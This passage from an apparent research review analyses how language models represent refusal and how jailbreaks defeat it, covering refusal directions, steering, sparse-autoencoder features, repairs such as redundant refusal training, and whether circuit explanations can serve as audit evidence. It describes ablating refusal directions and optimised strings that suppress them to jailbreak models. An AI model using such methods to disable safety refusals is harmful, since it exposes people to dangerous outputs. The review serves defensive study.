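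The finding matters for the firearms case because LOCA strengthened F at a closing marker, after the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found a pattern that fits harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, F may be a sign that the model is about to refuse, and would carry information about harm only because harm and refusal usually go together. Kumar and Ahuja's account would then be nearly circular, since it would amount to saying that the model complied because its refusal signal was weak. One could test this by applying the patch while asking the model whether the request is harmful.

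We also can't assume that the jailbreak stopped Llama from representing the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The information about harm was evidently still there. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two signals are separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to answer. Jailbreaks may differ in whether they suppress the harmfulness signal, and a label on one feature doesn't show whether that happened in the firearms case.

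### Many directions lead to a refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one such direction in each of 13 chat models. Later studies found more.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to have three properties. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it hardly changes the answers to harmless ones. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ for which every mixture

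$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by ablating 256 randomly chosen directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions became less effective, especially in small models.

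A single refusal signal can produce a cone, so finding a cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the model refuses when its activation points far enough along one direction $w$. If adding $b_1$ and adding $b_2$ both raise this signal, adding any mixture of them does too. Ablation is a harder test of the single-signal explanation. If harmful requests move the activation exactly along $w$, then ablating $r$ removes a share $(w\cdot r)^2$ of the signal, where both vectors have length one. For five perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1, so the weakest direction removes at most 20%. That would explain why the weakest directions became less effective in larger cones. Real models aren't this linear, so the calculation shows only that a cone is compatible with a single signal.

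In tests by Wollschläger and colleagues, ablating one direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions need not be independent. They therefore introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this standard and still worked as jailbreaks more often than random directions, although each new one tended to work less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together produced more successful jailbreaks, and ablating four or more produced more than ablating the usual refusal direction.

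Prompts can also affect these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text strings that would both jailbreak the model and suppress one of the independent directions. The strings they found suppressed it substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The five-change example is a reason for caution, because all five changes contribute to the same refusal score even though none affects another and each extra one moves the score further. Representational independence tests whether two directions influence each other, but directions that pass could still act on the same thing later in the model. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may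 have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. They computed a direction for each category by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts the model should decline. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from separate samples of the same category had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences between categories.

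Steering with these directions nevertheless had similar effects. On Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Both rates were 50% before steering because Joad and colleagues had balanced the test set that way. The directions' effects could not differ much when the model refused nearly everything, although Joad and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. The exception was on Qwen, where steering with the direction for incomplete questions left the two rates at 50% and 47%.

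The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all the refusals they classified cited the limits of the model's abilities. Most of the safety directions produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. LOCA's test would not distinguish between these directions, because it checks only whether the model refuses.

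Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Ablated direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (lowest to highest) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A simple model can account for most of this. Suppose each direction is an equal blend of a component that all 11 share and a component of its own. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, as in Gemma. Adding any of them pushes the activation equally far along the shared component, so steering has similar effects. Ablating one removes only half of the shared component, which may not be enough to stop a refusal. Averaging all 11 makes the separate components much smaller relative to the shared one, so ablating the average removes about 92% of the shared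 component.

Similarly, Joad and colleagues' autoencoder results show a small core of features that many categories share, along with others specific to particular topics or styles of refusal. So there is fairly good evidence for a shared refusal component, but several directions that contain it can look equally important when a researcher tests them only by steering.

### Can steering single out a direction?

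Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. They claim that no amount of steering can identify the direction that represents a concept. If one adds a vector $v$ to an activation with strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores on prompt $x$ become approximately

$$o(x,v,\alpha)\approx o(x)+\alpha J(x)\,v,$$

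where the matrix $J(x)$ gives the rate at which each output score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If $J(x)v_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, the model ignores movement along $v_0$, and

$$J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)v.$$

Steering with $v$ or with $v+v_0$ then has the same effect. Since $v_0$ can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish much, because $v_0$ does nothing. Treating $v+v_0$ as a second explanation is like treating "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" as a second cause of the fire. Minimality removes this kind of alternative. In the linear case, exactly one of the vectors with the same effect as $v$ is shortest, and we get it by removing the idle part:

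$$v^{*}=J^{+}Jv,$$

where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. If the model ignores the second coordinate, then (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5) all have the same effect, and (1, 0) is the shortest. This uniqueness depends on using Euclidean distance, and the shortest vector may not be the one that the model itself uses. But an idle component doesn't give the model a second way to produce the behaviour.

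The proof also has a gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt, so the proof needs a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt. It doesn't show that one exists, and $J$ differs from prompt to prompt. For example, the first coordinate might have no effect on one prompt and the second no effect on another, while every direction affects the output on at least one of them.

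Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions are idle by recording activations on 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation in only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and treated the rest as idle. However, 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so this method would find thousands of "idle" directions in any model of that size. A direction along which activations don't vary may also still affect the output, as the second coordinate did in the example of the patch that worked for the wrong reason. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions without variation are the same as those that don't affect the output.

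### Could the tests have found a difference?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait, they computed $v$ from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector. Automated classifiers scored the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted any $d$ below 0.2 as equivalent. The average $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

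These small values may reflect a weak test. The random vector had length 1, while $v$ kept its natural length. If $v$ had length 10, adding the random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect almost no difference even in a model that responded to every direction.

In another test, adding a random perpendicular vector as long as $v$ changed the output scores substantially. For formality in Qwen, steering with $v$ moved the scores by 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the two figures were 113.1 and 118.2.

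Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that, in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores only about 0.7 times as much as replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. But the random vector is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so replacing $v$ with it moves the activation about $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding a vector of that length. If only distance mattered, the ratio would be about $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, which is close to Qwen's ratios of 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so the perpendicular vectors had less effect there than distance alone would predict.

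Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared $v$ with a vector from a method that finds the direction along which activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet $d$ was only 0.19, so they treated the vectors as equivalent. But if $v$ makes the output more positive, a vector that points partly the opposite way should tend to make it more negative. It seems more likely that neither vector changed the classifier's scores much than that both had the same effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering works much better for some concepts, prompts and layers than for others, so a finding of "no difference" means little without evidence that the steering worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that it did, but the effect sizes in their tables compare steered outputs only with each other, not with unsteered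 ones.

They repeated the comparison on prompts like those used to compute $v$ and on prompts with a different topic or genre. On the first kind, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is not negligible even by their own standard. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores. But $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance would normally make $d$ smaller.

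Their broader conclusion, that a change in behaviour doesn't identify the direction behind a concept, is still reasonable. Wollschläger and colleagues and Joad and colleagues provide better evidence for it, because their alternative directions affect refusal and aren't just a known direction plus a component that has no effect. However, researchers can often recover the same vector twice, as Joad and colleagues did whenever they drew new prompts from the same category. The method and data almost completely determined that vector, but this doesn't show that the model uses it as a unit.

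### When the data can identify a concept

Some methods provably recover the right concepts under certain assumptions. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the differences between paired texts. Several concepts may change within a pair, and the researcher doesn't need to know which ones. The autoencoder has to rebuild each difference from as few changes as possible.

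The two dictionaries from the weapons example show why this helps. Dictionary A had features for "weapons" and "buying", and dictionary B had features for "buying weapons" and "weapons but not buying". Suppose half the pairs differ only in whether weapons are involved, and the other half only in whether buying is involved. Describing each difference takes one feature from dictionary A but two from dictionary B. Both rebuild the differences perfectly, but a preference for fewer changes selects A.

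Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. It can't tell which concept comes first or what units to measure it in, but it won't blend two concepts into one feature. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts, $z=Ac$.
- Each combination of concept changes has a distinct effect on the activations, which requires no more varying concepts than dimensions.
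- The changes in the data cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The last assumption is a problem for studying refusal. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the data and accepts every harmless one, harmfulness and refusal always change together, and the method can't separate them. Zhao and colleagues could separate them because they included prompts on which the model made the wrong decision. A researcher who wanted to apply Joshi and colleagues' method to jailbreaks would need such prompts too.

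The results depend heavily on the data. A score of 1 means the learned features match the labelled concepts perfectly, apart from order and scale. Gemma Scope is the public collection of ordinary autoencoders, and the linear probe is a classifier trained with the correct labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, single words | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
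| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method has a large advantage on simple words chosen to suit the assumptions, but almost none on refusal. The probe scored 0.90 on refusal, so the activations contained the information and the method failed to isolate it. Joshi and colleagues also departed from the conditions of the proof by using far more features than there were concepts to find, and by replacing the count of changes with their total size, which is easier to optimise. Their main results come from the last layer, where they think the linear assumption has the best theoretical support. The firearms explanations concern layers 3 and 11, where that assumption may be less accurate.

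### Claims that hold for every explanation

When several explanations are equally good, the safest claims are limited to what they have in common. No single change appears in all seven sets in the five-change example, but each set raises the refusal score by at least 10. We can therefore say that the jailbreak left the score too low, but not that it worked by suppressing A. Steering vectors that differ only by an idle component all have the same shortest version $v^*$, and Joad and colleagues' directions appear to share a refusal component.

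A claim about a subspace can also hold when claims about individual features don't. Dictionaries A and B span the same plane, so "the refusal depends on this plane" is true for either. Such a claim is useful only if the subspace is small, and a researcher would have to ablate the subspace on many prompts to show that refusal depends on it. Even then, other regions that control refusal may remain undiscovered, as Wollschläger and colleagues say of their cones.

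For the firearms jailbreak, this gives the following results:

| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| At the closing marker, the activation pointed less along F on the jailbreak than on the plain request. | Yes. The size of the patch measures this directly. |
| Restoring F and the "computer code" feature makes Llama refuse this prompt. | Yes, whether or not other patches would also work. |
| The jailbreak weakened a signal that supports refusal. | Probably, if the alternative lists act on the same signal. |
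| F represents harmfulness. | Unknown. Other explanations don't rule it out, but F may represent refusal. |
| The jailbreak worked by suppressing F. | Only if every alternative includes F or acts through it. |
| Llama failed to recognise that the request was harmful. | The patches don't show this, and some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal intact. |

To test the claim that the jailbreak worked by suppressing F, a researcher could rerun LOCA without letting it use F or similar directions. They could then apply any new list it finds while holding F at its jailbreak value at every token. A refusal would show that the model can refuse this prompt without F recovering.

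## Whether an explanation tells you what to repair

A developer could try to fix the model by strengthening the "harmful requests" feature even without knowing whether the firearms jailbreak worked by suppressing it. A good repair has to make the model refuse this prompt, resist other attacks, and still answer harmless requests.

Ties do no harm if the developer wants to fix only this prompt. In the five-change example, any of the seven sets restores the refusal. But fixing one prompt is also the easiest of the three goals, and a filter that blocks its exact wording would work just as well without a counterfactual explanation.

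Tied explanations can differ in how they affect other prompts. AC and AD both add 10 points to the refusal score on the original jailbreak, which is just enough. The same features may matter more or less elsewhere, as in these invented cases:

| Prompt | Score before repair | Effect of A | Effect of C | Effect of D | With AC | With AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak | 0 | +6 | +4 | +4 | 10, refuses | 10, refuses |
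| Another jailbreak | 0 | +6 | +1 | +5 | 7, complies | 11, refuses |
| Harmless question about knives | 3 | +1 | +1 | +7 | 5, answers | 11, refuses |

A repair that uses AC fails to stop the other jailbreak, and one that uses AD makes the model refuse a harmless question. Nobody could predict this from the original prompt, because the two sets score the same on it. Using all five features wouldn't help either, because every extra push towards refusal makes the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

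A developer also has to turn a LOCA list into a lasting change before it can serve as a repair, for instance by steering the listed features by fixed amounts on every prompt or by retraining the model. This is because the list's patches copy values from a plain version of the same request, which the developer won't have when a new jailbreak arrives.

### Removing a few features can fail

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tested one of the simplest repairs. They tried 30 jailbreak prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model, and four succeeded. For each of these, they compared the model's features on the jailbreak with those on a harmless prompt. They then ablated the three features whose activity had increased the most, but all four jailbreaks still worked.

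The abstract is more favourable than this result. It reports that targeted interventions improve the model's robustness, but the paper lists the failure of interventions on individual features among its contributions.

Four attacks are too few to settle the matter. A repair that worked half the time would still fail four times in a row in about 6% of cases. The choice of features was also weak, as Wagle and colleagues acknowledge, because a very active feature may have little effect on the output. The top three accounted for only about 15% of the activity that the attacks had added. The comparison prompts were also harmless, such as one about cooking techniques for a jailbreak that moved from cooking to explosives. Some of the added features may therefore have responded to the dangerous topic, and ablating those would, if anything, make a refusal less likely. So the experiment is evidence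 against ablating the most active features, but it provides little evidence about methods like LOCA, which choose sets of features for their effect.

A small repair could also fail because the model changes in response to it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied which features Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B depend on to refuse requests. Many of the features they identified (77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. These features seemed to be backups that switched on and supported the refusal only after other features were removed.

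An explanation of the unmodified model would leave such features out, because they have no effect until something else changes. After a repair, the developer may therefore need to search for explanations again.

The evidence for backups is better for Gemma than for Llama. On Llama, 74% of the dormant features switched on within the system tokens, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. Because that marker comes before the request, features that switch on there can't be reacting to harm. Their activation may be a side effect of the ablation. On Gemma, the dormant features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues strengthened them during a harmless question about meditation, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to answer.

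### Features that many refusals depend on

Other evidence suggests that some refusals have hardly any backup. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, examined five open models with one to eight billion parameters. In each, they picked 50 features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then tested the model without each one. For 78% to 100% of these features, depending on the model, at least one refusal turned into compliance. The most critical feature in each model affected 54% to 82.5% of the refusals they tested it on.

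These percentages cover only prompts on which the feature was active. Each is also the highest of 50 results, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat lower figures. Most of the features are in late layers. In Qwen3-8B, just over half are in the last layer, where a feature may simply mean "refuse".

There are fewer ties when a refusal can't happen without a certain feature. In the five-change example, there are seven explanations when refusal requires 10 points. If it required 20 of the available 22, losing any one change would stop the refusal, so the only explanation would be all five changes together. In general, a change that is necessary for refusal belongs to every sufficient set, as long as adding changes never undoes a refusal. A developer with several tied explanations could therefore check whether they share a necessary feature.

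Swain and Dutta also studied how jailbreaks affect these features. A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because other features suppress it. Methods that look only at active features miss both cases. To distinguish them, Swain and Dutta used an automated attack that rewrote refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the model complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features they report lost between 18% and 60% of their activity, while suppression from other features roughly doubled or tripled. The largest drop in the three chat models was 80%, in Qwen3-1.7B. Suppression alone turned some refusals into compliance with the prompt unchanged.

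LOCA can move an activation along any direction in its dictionary, so its list can include inactive features too. But the list wouldn't show what was suppressing a feature, so the developer wouldn't know whether to strengthen the feature or weaken whatever suppresses it.

Jailbreaks also don't always weaken the features that refusals depend on most. In Gemma 3 4B, the most critical feature became 16% more active under the attack. Strengthening it might still help, but wouldn't reverse anything the attack had done.

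### Restoring a critical feature rarely restores the refusal

Finding a critical feature isn't enough to show what needs repair, because restoring it may not bring the refusal back. Swain and Dutta tested this on 182 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2-2B by setting one feature at a time to its value on the original, refused prompt. The refusal returned in 27 cases (15%).

Features whose ablation affected more refusals weren't better at restoring them. The feature with the smallest ablation effect, 49% of refusals, restored the most (30%), while one that affected 82% restored none. With only ten features and about 18 prompts for each, this may be chance, but it gives no reason to choose a feature for repair by the size of its ablation effect.

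Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal needs several features together. Removing one feature can break refusal, but restoring one isn't enough to bring it back after an attack has disturbed the rest. The five-change example behaves this way when the model needs 20 points. The conclusion is also consistent with LOCA needing many patches in early layers of the chat version of this model.

The test has two weaknesses. This version of Gemma is a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as a chat assistant, and its refusals are often just deflections. Also, only three of the ten features had lost activity on the rewritten prompts. Restoring those three worked 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. The feature with the best result was more active on the jailbreaks than on the original prompts, at least on average over the prompt. Returning it to its original value would have weakened it, so its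 success can't show that restoring a suppressed feature works.

### Corrections that carry over to other attacks

An explanation of one jailbreak would be more useful for repairs if different attacks had something in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that the same intervention can counteract different types of attack. For each type, they averaged the change it caused in the activations of a middle layer. They then subtracted this vector while the model answered jailbreaks of many types, all of which had previously succeeded. Across four chat models, the average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. The vector from an attack that bans punctuation and long words left less than 1% of the jailbreaks working on each model.

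A random vector of the same length also reduced success, to between 57% and 71%, so disturbing the model explains part of the effect but far from all of it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kirch and colleagues, whose classifiers predicted the success of familiar kinds of attack much better than that of new kinds, which suggests that different kinds of attack work differently inside the model. But a classifier has to detect what an attack did, whereas a correction only has to push the model towards refusing. In the five-change example, anything that adds 10 points restores the refusal, regardless of which features the attack weakened. Ball and colleagues also found signs of different mechanisms. The attacks that weakened the model's harmfulness signal most weren't the most successful, and one attack that succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen weakened the signal comparatively little.

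So a correction that transfers is encouraging for repairs but only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Transfer also doesn't show how the correction affects harmless requests. Ball and colleagues tested the corrections on jailbreaks, and a general push towards refusal could easily affect other requests too. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with refusal directions, for example, it refused over 90% of harmless prompts.

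Short explanations may also transfer less well than these vectors, which change the whole activation at every token. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that small groups of features linked to harmful answers were largely specific to the prompt, and that two ways of choosing the groups worked about equally well. But they compared the prompts with harmless rewrites of the same prompts, so their results don't directly measure transfer between attacks.

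### Changing many features at once

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, built a defence from many features instead of a minimal set. They compared about 2,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak. They looked for features that consistently changed on the words of the request. Whenever the model runs, the defence moves these features back by their average change. The defence usually needed tens to hundreds of features to work well.

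The features came from five types of attack, but the defence also helped against seven other types and against an attack that adapts its prompts to the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results got worse when Assogba and colleagues chose features by comparing whole prompts instead of only the words of the request, and also when they dropped the consistency requirement. When they did both, the model became safer only by becoming nearly useless. This is fairly good evidence that locating the right features helps with a repair, although locating them took thousands of prompts rather than an explanation of a single jailbreak.

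The table shows the safest settings that lowered general knowledge, instruction following and fluency by at most 10 points each. The safety score is out of 100 and reflects how harmful the answers are, so it isn't comparable to an attack success rate. The last two columns are for a much simpler defence, which reminds the model in the prompt to behave responsibly.

| Model | Original safety | Feature defence: safety | Feature defence: instruction following | Reminder: safety | Reminder: instruction following |
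|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | +9.4 | −9.4 | +6.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | +14.3 | −9.1 | +7.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | +6.5 | −6.8 | +9.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | +17.1 | −7.4 | +10.9 | +1.8 |

On three models, the feature defence improved safety more than the reminder did, but it made them noticeably worse at following instructions. On Llama, the reminder was better in both respects. With no limit on the losses, the feature defence raised safety to about 99 on every model, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100, and gibberish counts as safe by this measure.

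The defence also shows when a tie between explanations makes no difference to a repair. If $S$ is the set of chosen features, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $\Delta_i$ its average change and $\alpha$ the strength, the repair moves every activation from $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i .$$

The sum is the same for every prompt, so even a repair with hundreds of features adds one fixed vector. Two lists with equal sums are therefore the same repair, even if they share no features. In the earlier example, the "weapons" and "buying" patches together add the same vector as the single "buying weapons" patch. A developer can compute and compare the vectors for two tied lists before running any tests.

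### Building in more ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's method for giving models redundant refusal directions doesn't require an explanation of any jailbreak. It trains models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The table shows the average success rate of six attacks and the share of requests the model answers in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

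| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | XSTest answered before | XSTest answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Coalson and Hong report that the repaired models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average. That figure combines ordinary instructions, of which the models answered about 97%, with suspicious-sounding requests from XSTest, where the average fell from 92% to 80%. The XSTest figures come from only 50 prompts per model. The training data also included other XSTest prompts, so the models might refuse other kinds of suspicious-sounding requests more often. The defence was uneven too, with one attack still succeeding 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

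Redundancy seems to be at least part of why the method works. On Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks weakened the five most active refusal directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed them all. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions found in training, attack success rose to only 1%. In a version trained without the cumulative ablation, it rose to 97%. But redundancy may not be the only way to achieve this level of safety. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing when something disturbs its activations, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for Coalson and Hong's method, a difference that could be due to chance. The methods differed more clearly on harmless requests, of which the models with latent adversarial training answered only 77.6%.

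This kind of repair increases the number of ties. A model with more ways to refuse has more sufficient sets, and an attacker has to disable something in each. A developer should therefore welcome these ties, even though they make any single explanation less informative.

### A test for choosing between tied explanations

Suppose LOCA finds two lists of patches at layer 11, either of which makes Llama refuse the firearms jailbreak. To see which list would better guide a repair, the developer could turn each into a fixed vector, using the formula above, and compare the vectors. If they are nearly identical, the choice doesn't matter.

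If they differ, the developer should adjust the strength of each repair until the model refuses the same small share of harmless requests under both, say 2%. Otherwise, one list could look better just because its repair makes the model refuse more of everything. The harmless requests should include many that sound dangerous, because a crude repair does the most damage to those. A second set of harmless requests, not used in the adjustment, would show whether the 2% rate holds.

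The developer would then try both repairs on the same jailbreaks, using types of attack that weren't used to find the lists. Some of the attacks should adapt to each repaired model, since real attackers would. The developer would also need to grade complete answers, not just their first tokens. If one repair let through 10% of attacks and the other 20%, the developer would need roughly 200 attacks per repair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

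The comparison should also include a random vector and the usual refusal direction, each at a strength that meets the same 2% limit. If the refusal direction stops as many attacks as the better list, the developer can repair the model without either explanation.

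## Whether an explanation can serve as audit evidence

A developer can test a repair by checking whether it stops new attacks, without knowing which explanation is right. An auditor who reads an explanation in a company's report has no such test. To rely on the explanation, the auditor needs to know that another competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion about the same model, and that the company couldn't pick the explanation it liked best. The two analysts' lists of patches can differ, as long as they support the same claim.

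Published research sometimes falls short of this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often such disagreements arise in analyses of how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name in a sentence, a task that Chen and colleagues also studied. Each analysis searched for a circuit, and a fixed program then turned the circuit into a statement that a company might file with a regulator. A typical statement was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is distributed over many components.

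An analyst has to make seven choices, and Mahale took the options for each from published software. The last column shows how often two analyses would still produce different statements if everyone made that one choice the same way.

| Choice | Options that ran | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Method of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Type of corrupted prompt that supplies replacement values | 4 | 70.9% |
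| Metric used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

A seventh objective crashed every time because of a software error. Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so 15,840 distinct combinations remained. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, which left 7,561 statements to compare. Only 13 of the 3,960 combinations that used the comprehensiveness metric failed this way, compared with 78% of those that used sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining statements instead of the planned 25%.

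### The flip rate and the filability rule

Mahale calls the share of pairs with different statements the flip rate. Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five conclude that a behaviour depends on early layers, three say late layers and two say middle layers. There are 45 pairs of analysts. The "early" group contains 10 agreeing pairs, the "late" group 3 and the "middle" group 1, so 31 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 69%. In general, if $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the flip rate is

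$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of analyses that give the most common statement. The statement is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts must agree. The example fails because only five do. If eight said "early" and two said "late", the statement would pass, although 16 of the 45 pairs of analysts (36%) would disagree.

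On GPT-2, the flip rate was 73.2% and the most common statement had a share of 41.1%, so it failed even at 20%, the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components. The runner-up, with 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and few components. The simplest kind of statement, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible versions, but 39.5% of pairs still differed.

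The 73.2% shows how freely a company could choose its answer while using only methods it could defend. It is not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, because Mahale's calculation gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas real analysts may tend to use the same defaults.

### Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The accepted circuits contained from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale removed every mention of size from the statements, leaving only references to early, middle or late layers, the flip rate fell to 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size, it fell to 27.1%. That is still above the 20% limit Mahale set before running the study, but fixing the size helped more than fixing any of the seven choices.

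Mahale breaks down a nearly identical figure, 27.5%, by circuit size; this figure is for statements that can mention size. Among circuits with 10 connections, 45% of pairs differed, while none did among those with 5,000 or 10,000. Circuits with 10 or 10,000 connections supply about 89% of the equal-size pairs, so the 27.5% is largely an average of 45% and zero. The conflict between the two most common statements also seems to be mainly between very large and very small circuits. About two-thirds of the "early layers, many components" statements appear to come from circuits with 10,000 connections.

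An auditor could therefore remove much of the disagreement by specifying a circuit size. But agreement among large circuits is trivial, because a circuit with 10,000 connections includes nearly a third of the model. Even random circuits of that size always produced the same statement.

The random circuits also show that the searches find something real. At equal sizes, 42.3% of pairs of random circuits gave different statements, compared with 27.5% of pairs of discovered ones. The discovered circuits' higher agreement came from those with up to 200 connections, while from 500 to 2,000 the random circuits agreed with each other more often.

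Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections would pass the filability rule with a perfect score, although they don't explain how the model performs the task. A company could also pass by making its statement so vague that every analysis supports it. The rule would be more useful if it also required random circuits of the same size to fail.

### Could the circuits be interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues found that circuits which look different can be interchangeable. If Mahale's circuits were interchangeable, the conflicting statements might all describe one mechanism. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits gave right and wrong answers on the same prompts. The pairs matched on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance matches, with 0 meaning chance-level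 agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

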